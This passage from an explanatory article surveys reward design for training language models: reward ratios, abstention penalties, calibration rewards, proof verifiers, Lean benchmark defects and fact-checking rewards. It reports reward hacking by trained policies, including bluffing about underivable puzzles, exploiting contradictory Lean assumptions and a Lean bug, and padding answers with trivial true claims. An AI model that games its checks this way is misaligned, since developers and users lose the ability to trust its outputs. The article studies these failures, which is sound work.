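| 0.95 | 68 to 85% in four runs | 0 to 1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The lottery results match the simple comparison of the ratio with 1. With the checker, attempts survived in some runs that started slightly below this threshold, because training improved them. In the runs that started at 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. The race in the paper's title is between attempts improving and bluffs crowding them out. In the runs that started at 0.80, attempts died out before they had improved enough.

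The word "bluffing" implies that the policy still had information about which goals were underivable. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. In the ten collapsed models from this starting point, a random derivable puzzle still scored higher than a random underivable one 92 to 99% of the time. The activations still contained the information, but the models' answers no longer reflected it. This supports the term "bluffing" but isn't evidence of an intention to deceive.

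### Code, and the cost of paying too much

For the code experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov made buggy versions of short Python problems by changing one detail. In one example, a function for the terms of an arithmetic progression multiplies by n − 2 instead of n − 1, so it returns 7 instead of 9. Half of the training prompts had such a bug. Hidden tests could have exposed all of these bugs, but the reward ignored those tests when the policy output "correct", to simulate bugs that tests miss.

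They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, once at each ratio. The results below are from step 100, except for Phi's run at 1.25, which lasted 200 steps.

| $pr/b$ at the start | Buggy programs called buggy, Qwen | Buggy programs called buggy, Phi | Correct programs called correct, Qwen | Correct programs called correct, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 65% | 80% | 74% |
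| 0.95 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 49% | 97% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 66% | 79% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 87% | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, recognition of buggy programs first fell to 0% for Qwen and 7% for Phi and was still recovering when training ended, as the correction for correct programs predicts. The opposite problem appeared at a ratio of 3. The reward for answering "buggy" on buggy programs was now so high that the policies also gave that answer about half the time on correct ones, where it earned nothing. Rewards on each kind of program thus affect answers on the other. Bottman and Oblomkov had calculated from the untrained models that this overuse of "buggy" would begin at a ratio of about 2.2.

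Counting only reported bugs would favor a reward ratio of 3, but at that ratio, accuracy averaged over buggy and correct programs was 4 points lower than before training for Qwen and unchanged for Phi. At a ratio of 2, accuracy was about 3 points higher than before training for both models. In another run, Qwen was trained only on buggy programs at a ratio of 1.25. The early dip disappeared, but after 30 steps the policy called every correct program buggy.

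Since $p$ rises during training, a developer can start with a generous reward and reduce it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on harder logic puzzles, where the initial success rate was 66%. They first rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised the rate to 77%, and then switched to a reward that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.92. Three runs ended 78 to 82% honest, compared with 20 to 47% for three runs that used the second reward from the start.

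The evidence for the threshold is good on the logic puzzles but weaker on code, where one run per setting narrows it only to between 0.95 and 2. All the models were small, at 3.8 billion parameters or fewer. Still, the advice to measure $p$ before choosing the reward is easy to follow, and a developer can repeat the measurement during training.

### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

A policy that is unsure of an answer can also decline to give one. A rule checker usually gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is then never the best choice. Suppose that a policy has a 30% chance of being right. If it answers, it earns

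$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

on average, and if it abstains, it earns 0. Even a blind guess among four options is worth 0.25. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the expected reward for answering becomes

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$$

and the policy does better to abstain.

When wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, only correct answers score higher than the rest of a GRPO group, so the policy has to answer to earn a higher reward. On a question the policy never answers correctly, every reward is 0, so it doesn't learn to abstain there either.

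Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize benchmarks, which developers use to compare finished models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses on a scale, but they suspect that even there, admitting ignorance may score lower than making up facts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is therefore positive exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 9 for 90%. Some exams for people, including older versions of the SAT,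 the American college admission test, have long used such penalties.

### What penalties do in training

A penalty that is right for a single decision can still go wrong in training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Because "I don't know" guarantees a reward of 0, the policy may say it even when it could have answered correctly. If $p$ is the model's accuracy when it answers, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward at $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, which is 2.34 here.

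With penalties of 0.59 and 1.87, the trained policies abstained on at most 3% of new problems. With a penalty of 2.93, slightly above the threshold, the policy still answered 94%, because its accuracy had risen past the required 75% within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.4, two policies abstained on at least 99% of the problems, including every one that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts.

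An ideal policy would have kept answering those easy problems, whatever the penalty for errors elsewhere. The trained policies had apparently learned to abstain in general instead of deciding problem by problem. The penalty that caused this is close to the 9 points that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a 90% threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its analysis of such collapses as a caveat to their proposal.

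Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the intended penalty. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because the division removes the scale. Answering therefore has a positive expected advantage whenever the policy is right more than half the time, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov credit *Abstention as an Action* with this result.

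Developers have tried several ways to set the payments:

- **A fixed value for abstaining.** *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know". A value of 0 means that the policy should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and a value of 0.4 raises this to 70%.
- **Different rewards for unanswerable questions.** *Abstain-R1* (2026) pays 0.3 for "I don't know" if a question has no answer, and 1 if the policy also identifies the missing information. On answerable questions, "I don't know" costs 1 point and a wrong answer costs nothing. This can teach a policy to spot defective questions, but it strongly favors guessing when the question is sound and the policy simply doesn't know.
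- **A threshold in the prompt.** He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to answer or abstain according to an accuracy target that the user sets. Earlier attempts had produced models that behaved much the same for every target. The researchers preserved the differences between targets in the training signal and changed the rewards on a schedule to keep training stable.

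### Paying for stated confidence

Abstention forces a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer. A policy could instead always answer and state how likely it is to be right, leaving the user to decide what to do with a 30% answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is

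$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns a total reward of 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.3, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one −0.09.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

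The last form shows that the policy earns the most, $p^2$, when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. A policy with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 if it says 30%, but −0.27 if it says 90%. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy also still does best by finding the answer most likely to be right.

Other scoring rules can remove this second incentive. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but adding it to correctness would give the policy in this example 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. The policy could get 0 by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1 point. Damani and colleagues warn that rewards for calibration alone, which some earlier methods used, can also encourage deliberately wrong answers.

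They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. To compute it, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

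| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about 1 point. On mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The reward mattered much more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained only for correctness lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the extra reasoning reached 0.09.

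A model can have a low calibration error and still be unable to recognize its mistakes. If it is right 62% of the time, it could state 62% confidence for every answer and be perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, this was 69% for RLCR, where chance would give 50%. Its confidence is therefore a useful signal, but a weak one for deciding which individual answers to trust.

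An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Damani and colleagues also report that the model can assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on mathematics improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Follow-ups from 2026

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward forces a trade-off between them. They prove that updates that raise accuracy partly conflict with those that improve calibration when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination when trained with RLCR, compared with 40.0% with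 ordinary GRPO.

That example overstates the loss in mathematics, because the exam has only 30 problems. RLCR did worse than GRPO with stated confidence on two of the five mathematics benchmarks and better on three, and its average was 0.9 points lower. Accuracy also fell on all three coding benchmarks, by 1 to 5 points. The $p^2$ reward may contribute to losses on hard problems, because it is nearly flat when $p$ is small. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under ordinary scoring but 0.0075 under RLCR.

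To fix this, Ma and colleagues give the two parts of the response separate advantages. The reasoning and answer receive the usual correctness reward, while the confidence statement is rewarded for being close to a target that combines the response's correctness with its group's success rate. Average accuracy in mathematics was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and calibration error was slightly lower (0.128 compared with 0.139).

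Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found no loss of accuracy from RLCR with the same model, but they identified a different obstacle. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, so training rarely has a chance to reward low confidence. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

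Two other papers report the same pattern. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, confidence on coding problems clusters at a few values shared by right and wrong answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 through 437 steps of training with a reward like RLCR's, although its accuracy was between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the result doesn't show that the method fails on larger models.

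Wang and colleagues add a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning to spread out the stated confidence values. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target that is the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 40% of the answers are right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The training data contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only from responses with right answers. With RLCR afterwards, the calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by about 2 points on both.

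All these rewards still need a checker to decide whether the answer was right, and a single confidence value suits a single answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a request for a biography fits this scheme poorly. They could count a biography with any false statement as an error, but it would be more natural to consider how many of its statements are false.

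## Why long answers are hard to check

A rule checker for the planet question extracts one letter and compares it with the stored answer. A biography of a physicist might contain fifty statements about dates, places and discoveries, any of which could be false. A checker would have to find every statement, work out which are true, and decide whether the true ones make a good account of the physicist's life.

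Length alone is not the problem, because some long answers are easy to check. Solving a sudoku takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished grid. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a blog post from 2025, lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A system can check many solutions at once.
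4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank different solutions to the same problem.

A closed-form question with a sound answer key meets the first four conditions. It fails the fifth because an answer is either right or wrong, though Wei notes that averaging over many questions gives a graded score. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is more of a rule of thumb, since nobody has a scale for either quantity, but the conditions help to separate the ways open-ended answers are hard to check.

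### Where open-ended answers fail

"Name a Dutch soccer player" has thousands of right answers. Wei points out that a list of famous players would help, but many answers would still take work to check, because a name missing from the list may be correct. Nobody can write such a list for an essay question, because two good essays may not share a single sentence.

Errors can also be anywhere in the text. Suppose an essay on the Thirty Years' War makes fifty factual statements and gets one date wrong. A checker that examines ten statements at random will miss the error 80% of the time. Checking every statement is slow, and Wei observes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

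A good answer usually needs several qualities, and improving one may harm another. For example, one report on paying for a tram line might cover six funding methods and contain two errors, while another covers three methods and contains none. Because the reward is a single number, the developer has to decide how many errors are as bad as one missing method. The policy will then optimize for that weighting, whether or not the developer chose it carefully.

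Some checks are too slow or expensive to run during training. Wei's example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose but years to test. Even ordinary fact-checking is expensive at the scale of training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long response. Its training run used about 4,000 prompts with four responses each, so human checking would have cost around $64,000 for one pass through a small dataset.

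Finally, competent people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors often differed over which response was better, and people also disagree when there is a right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), raters marked errors in the reasoning behind technical answers, and they disagreed most about exploratory passages, where a model tries out an idea and may later drop it. People can differ over whether a mistake there counts as an error or is just part of thinking through the problem.

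### Tasks that a policy cannot repeat

Even a clear and accurate check may not be enough to train a model on a task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), argues that the task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. His example is using a computer to shop online. Anyone can verify whether the right item was ordered, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but this has so far taken a lot of labor. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly said that training environments must be resettable, efficient and rewardable.

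This matters especially for GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. A policy can answer the planet question eight times in a few seconds, but a lawyer can't argue the same case eight times before the same jury. Patel also mentions building a business and winning an election, where the result may take months or years and depends on much besides the policy's actions.

A policy can write eight essays as easily as eight multiple-choice letters, but the essays are harder to score. Patel's condition matters when the score depends on what happens after someone uses the text, as with legal or medical advice.

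Long attempts also yield little information per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before a machine check provides a single bit of information, whether the answer is right or wrong. If only the last step of a forty-step derivation is wrong, GRPO also discourages the thirty-nine correct steps, because it gives every token in the attempt the same advantage.

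### Right answers from flawed derivations

The opposite error is rewarding a derivation that contains a mistake but ends with the right answer. This can easily happen on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess or eliminate options. The answer to a mathematics problem is much harder to guess, but a long derivation has many steps, and the reward checks none of them.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific text. They checked its solutions to 100 MATH problems by hand, 20 from each of five difficulty levels, and estimated that 8% of its right answers came from incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. The overall figure is low because it is a weighted average and most of Minerva's right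 answers were to easier problems.

The 30% figure for the hardest level is very uncertain. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, so it probably comes from six answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Another estimate is more relevant to training because it covers the rare successes that GRPO reinforces most. On problems where only one of 256 attempts had the right answer, about 30% of those single successes had flawed reasoning.

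*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the faulty reasoning behind correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone. Sometimes the mistake cancels out, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the required answer is |x|. Sometimes the model checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that this holds for every n, which happens to be true. The paper uses the term "miracle steps" for cases where the derivation breaks down and the correct expression then appears without justification.

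These flaws are not equally serious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines 24 solutions that had a right answer and at least one reasoning error:

| Type of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory passage, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In an additional claim that the question did not ask for | 7 |
| In a calculation, but too small to change the conclusion | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

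The number of solutions counted as flawed would range from two under a lenient definition of an error to all 24 under a strict one. Published rates are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same definition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that invalid reasoning behind right answers was extremely rare on 500 MATH problems but common when models had to choose the better of two responses. The MATH result looks inconsistent with Lewkowycz and colleagues' results, but the paper tested newer models and may have used a looser definition of an error.

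### Whether answer-only rewards improve reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues tested whether their theorem that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average holds in practice. Earlier researchers had found that a base model often catches up with its RLVR-trained version when both get hundreds of attempts per problem, and had concluded that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the correct answers the base model reached only after many attempts were lucky guesses.

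That is plausible for the benchmark they used, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained further in *DAPO*. The further-trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 exams at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Memorization can't explain its lead on the 2025 exam, which was published after Qwen2.5-32B's training data ended.

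A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but a small model may well rate a trained model's solutions higher because they are presented more tidily. The results also come mainly from one pair of models. On MATH and another competition benchmark, the trained model had little advantage, and on a set with many physics problems it had none. The evidence supports little beyond an improvement on hard mathematics with numerical answers.

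Their own training run also shows where the improvement slows down. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, nearly all the policy's answers to the easier questions were right, and a substantial share of those still had flawed reasoning. GRPO's treatment of ties may explain this. Suppose that 60% of responses reason correctly and always get the right answer, while the other 40% have flawed reasoning but still get it 95% of the time. The overall success rate is 98%, so all eight responses in a group are right 85% of the time, and those groups produce no update. The policy has almost stopped learning from the question, although nearly two in five of its right answers rest on flawed reasoning.

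Rewarding the steps as well as the final answer might keep training the model toward correctness, but step rewards cause errors of their own. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters made derivation and arithmetic errors when rewarded only for the final answer, and its solutions often contradicted themselves when it was rewarded only for the steps. Combining the two rewards led to fewer severe errors. The model was tiny by current standards, so these results are only suggestive.

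### Proofs scored by a trained verifier

A final-answer reward is useless for a question such as "Show that there are infinitely many primes", because the conclusion is in the question and any response can end with it. The reward has to be based on the argument instead.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to do this for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They collected 17,503 problems from competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a proof verifier by reinforcement learning. It had to list the problems in a proof and give a score $s'$, and its reward was

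$$1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the mathematicians' score. (It got nothing if it ignored the required format.) Scoring proofs thus became a closed-form task with three possible answers, which meant that it had the weakness of other closed-form tasks. The verifier could give a bad proof the correct score of 0 and justify it with a fault that wasn't there.

The researchers added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's critiques on whether the faults existed and justified the score. The researchers then trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. An invented fault now reduced the verifier's reward even when the score was correct. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.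 The true gain in quality may be smaller, because the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier.

The trained verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proof in the same format. If the proof gets a score of $s$ and the self-assessment a score of $z$, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,z$$

The value of $z$ depends on how close the policy's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it lists are real. The table shows the highest reward the policy can get in several cases.

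| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof fails, admitting the failure earns a reward of 0.24 and claiming that the proof works earns nothing. Rewarding "I don't know" may lead a cautious policy to stop trying. This scheme avoids that problem because the policy attempts the proof first, and honestly reporting a failed attempt earns as much as honestly reporting no attempt.

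As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the scoring of these examples. The verifier examines each proof many times, and meta-verification tests every critique that reports a fault. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are left out. This works because confirming a specific fault is easier than finding it. But a proof can also get 1 because every critique missed the same mistake, and training on that label would reinforce the verifier's tendency to miss it.

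The results suggest that this did not happen often enough to ruin training. Using a search that kept revising proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the search reached its limit, the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier's judgment. Such grading relies on broad agreement among experts about what makes an argument valid, which exists in mathematics but not for an essay on foreign policy.

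### Turning a proof into a yes-or-no check

Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, avoids the need for a judge. The statement about primes becomes "for every natural number n, there is a prime number p greater than n", written in Lean's notation. Lean turns the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel rejects the proof if any inference is invalid.

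A formal proof of ten thousand lines is marked right or wrong, like a multiple-choice answer. Any valid proof passes, and a mistake anywhere makes it fail. The check is also easy to repeat, and thousands of copies of a policy can attempt the same theorem. By 2025 this was already enough for difficult problems. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, solved five of the six Olympiad problems that year.

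A proof checker's verdict applies only to the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines how well such statements match the problems they are supposed to express. Automated checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program could certify the defect, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem. The totals count some problems more than once because the versions overlap. Half of the certified defects are a single type of mistake in one benchmark, ProverBench, which contained unproved assumptions that a proof could simply cite.

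Many defects come from differences between Lean's conventions and ordinary mathematics. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0, so the claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false when n = 0. If a dataset contains such a statement, every attempted proof fails and the policy learns nothing from it.

Other translations make the problem too easy. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version left out the equality cases. A problem in another benchmark, CombiBench, had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a policy could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. If the training data contains many such problems, the policy may well learn to look for contradictions first.

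Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had certified defects. The original statements were impossible to prove, so two provers had solved none of them. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, repairing weakened statements lowered scores. A benchmark with both kinds of defect can therefore have a believable average score, because one kind lowers the score and the other raises it.

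Finding such mismatches requires judgment, which Lean was supposed to make unnecessary. On a set of 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The audit itself contains a debatable case. It lists the Lean version of a theorem from a linear algebra textbook as defective for omitting a necessary assumption, that the space is finite-dimensional. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions under the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses, so the Lean version is more general than the original rather than false.

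Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that in 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved the Lean version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list of open problems without human help. The proof was valid and surprisingly simple, because the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found the proof. The method is still useful despite such errors, since the same effort also formalized solutions to about ten Erdős problems with little human work. But a person has to read the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

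Policies can also exploit faults in the software around the kernel. A bug in Lean, fixed in version 4.20.0, let one search command report success even when no theorem had passed the normal kernel check. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A stricter checking program now restricts what a proof may assume.

Translating ordinary answers into Lean during training would extend the method to more questions, but translation errors would then affect the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision is 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong. Translation also wouldn't help with a report on tram funding, which has no formal equivalent.

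### Checking factual answers claim by claim

Biographies and explanations have no single answer to check, so the usual method is to check each claim separately. A language model splits the response into claims, such as "she was born in Vienna". A search engine looks for evidence on each claim, and a language model classifies the claim as supported or unsupported based on that evidence. If $F$ of $T$ claims are supported, the factual precision is $F/T$.

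Automated fact-checking of long answers was originally a way to evaluate finished models, and it was too slow for training. One such system, VeriScore, took about two minutes per response, so checking Chen and colleagues' roughly 16,000 training responses one after another would have taken about 22 days. They ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, using 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking, and cut the average to under five seconds per response.

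Precision is flawed as a reward because a response with only one claim, if it is correct, scores 100%, the same as a response with fifty correct claims. Suppose a policy can state five facts that each have a 95% chance of being correct and fifteen others that each have a 70% chance. Its expected precision is 95% if it gives only the first five and about 76% if it gives all twenty. Leaving out the less certain facts therefore raises the expected reward, even though most of them are probably correct.

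To prepare their model for reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Their reward for reinforcement learning therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

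The first term is a version of precision, the second rewards additional supported claims, and $W$ is 1 if a language model picks the response over one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with different combinations of these terms and tested on six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's response over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
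|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward alone increased the number of supported claims, despite the paper's warning about short answers. The likely reason is the 1 in the denominator, which Chen and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero but which also penalizes brevity. One correct claim earns 1/2, ten earn 10/11 and fifty earn 50/51, so the reward favors answers with more than one claim.

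Many of the extra claims also had little to do with the question, as the falling win rate indicates. When the researchers asked an early version "Who is Leon Wildes?", it called him an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this problem worse. The relevance term corrected it in GPT-4o's evaluation, but the study had no human evaluation.

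*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a reward for accuracy can make answers shorter. Its strictest reward is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a response with ten claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with twenty earns it 36% of the time. The policy therefore earns more reward by making fewer claims, even when every claim is equally likely to be correct.

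A reward for support was compared with a reward for coverage, which scores how many points from a question-specific checklist the response includes. A third reward combined both with a small term for relevance.

| Reward | Fully supported answers, Qwen3-4B | Coverage, Qwen3-4B | Claims, Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers, DeepSeek 8B | Coverage, DeepSeek 8B | Claims, DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
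| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone cut the number of claims by about a quarter in one model and by more than half in the other. Rewarding coverage alone made both models write much more and get more of it wrong. The combined reward improved on the untrained models in both respects, but it produced fewer fully supported answers than the support reward alone. The weights determine where the policy falls between these extremes, and no experiment can determine which point is right for every user. A patient asking about drug interactions and a student looking for essay ideas would probably want different weights.

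Scoring answers by their error rate also encourages padding. If two of ten claims are false, the error rate is 20%, and adding ten trivial true claims lowers it to 10% without correcting either error. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that penalties based on such rates are open to reward hacking in long answers. Its developers group claims that mean the same thing and check one from each group, so repetition no longer helps. A policy can still lower its error rate by adding new but unnecessary true claims.

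Calculating recall, the share of relevant facts that a response includes, requires a list of everything a good answer should contain. For most open questions, no such list exists. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a checklist of verified facts that the model could already state before training. The checklist allows training to reward recall as well as precision without web searches. But it omits any important fact that the original model never stated, so leaving that fact out of a response doesn't lower the reward.

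## Comparing free-form answers with a reference

A rule checker can't make much use of some references, such as a chemistry answer that can be worded in many ways or a sample essay for a writing prompt. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the real mathematics exam questions they examined had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

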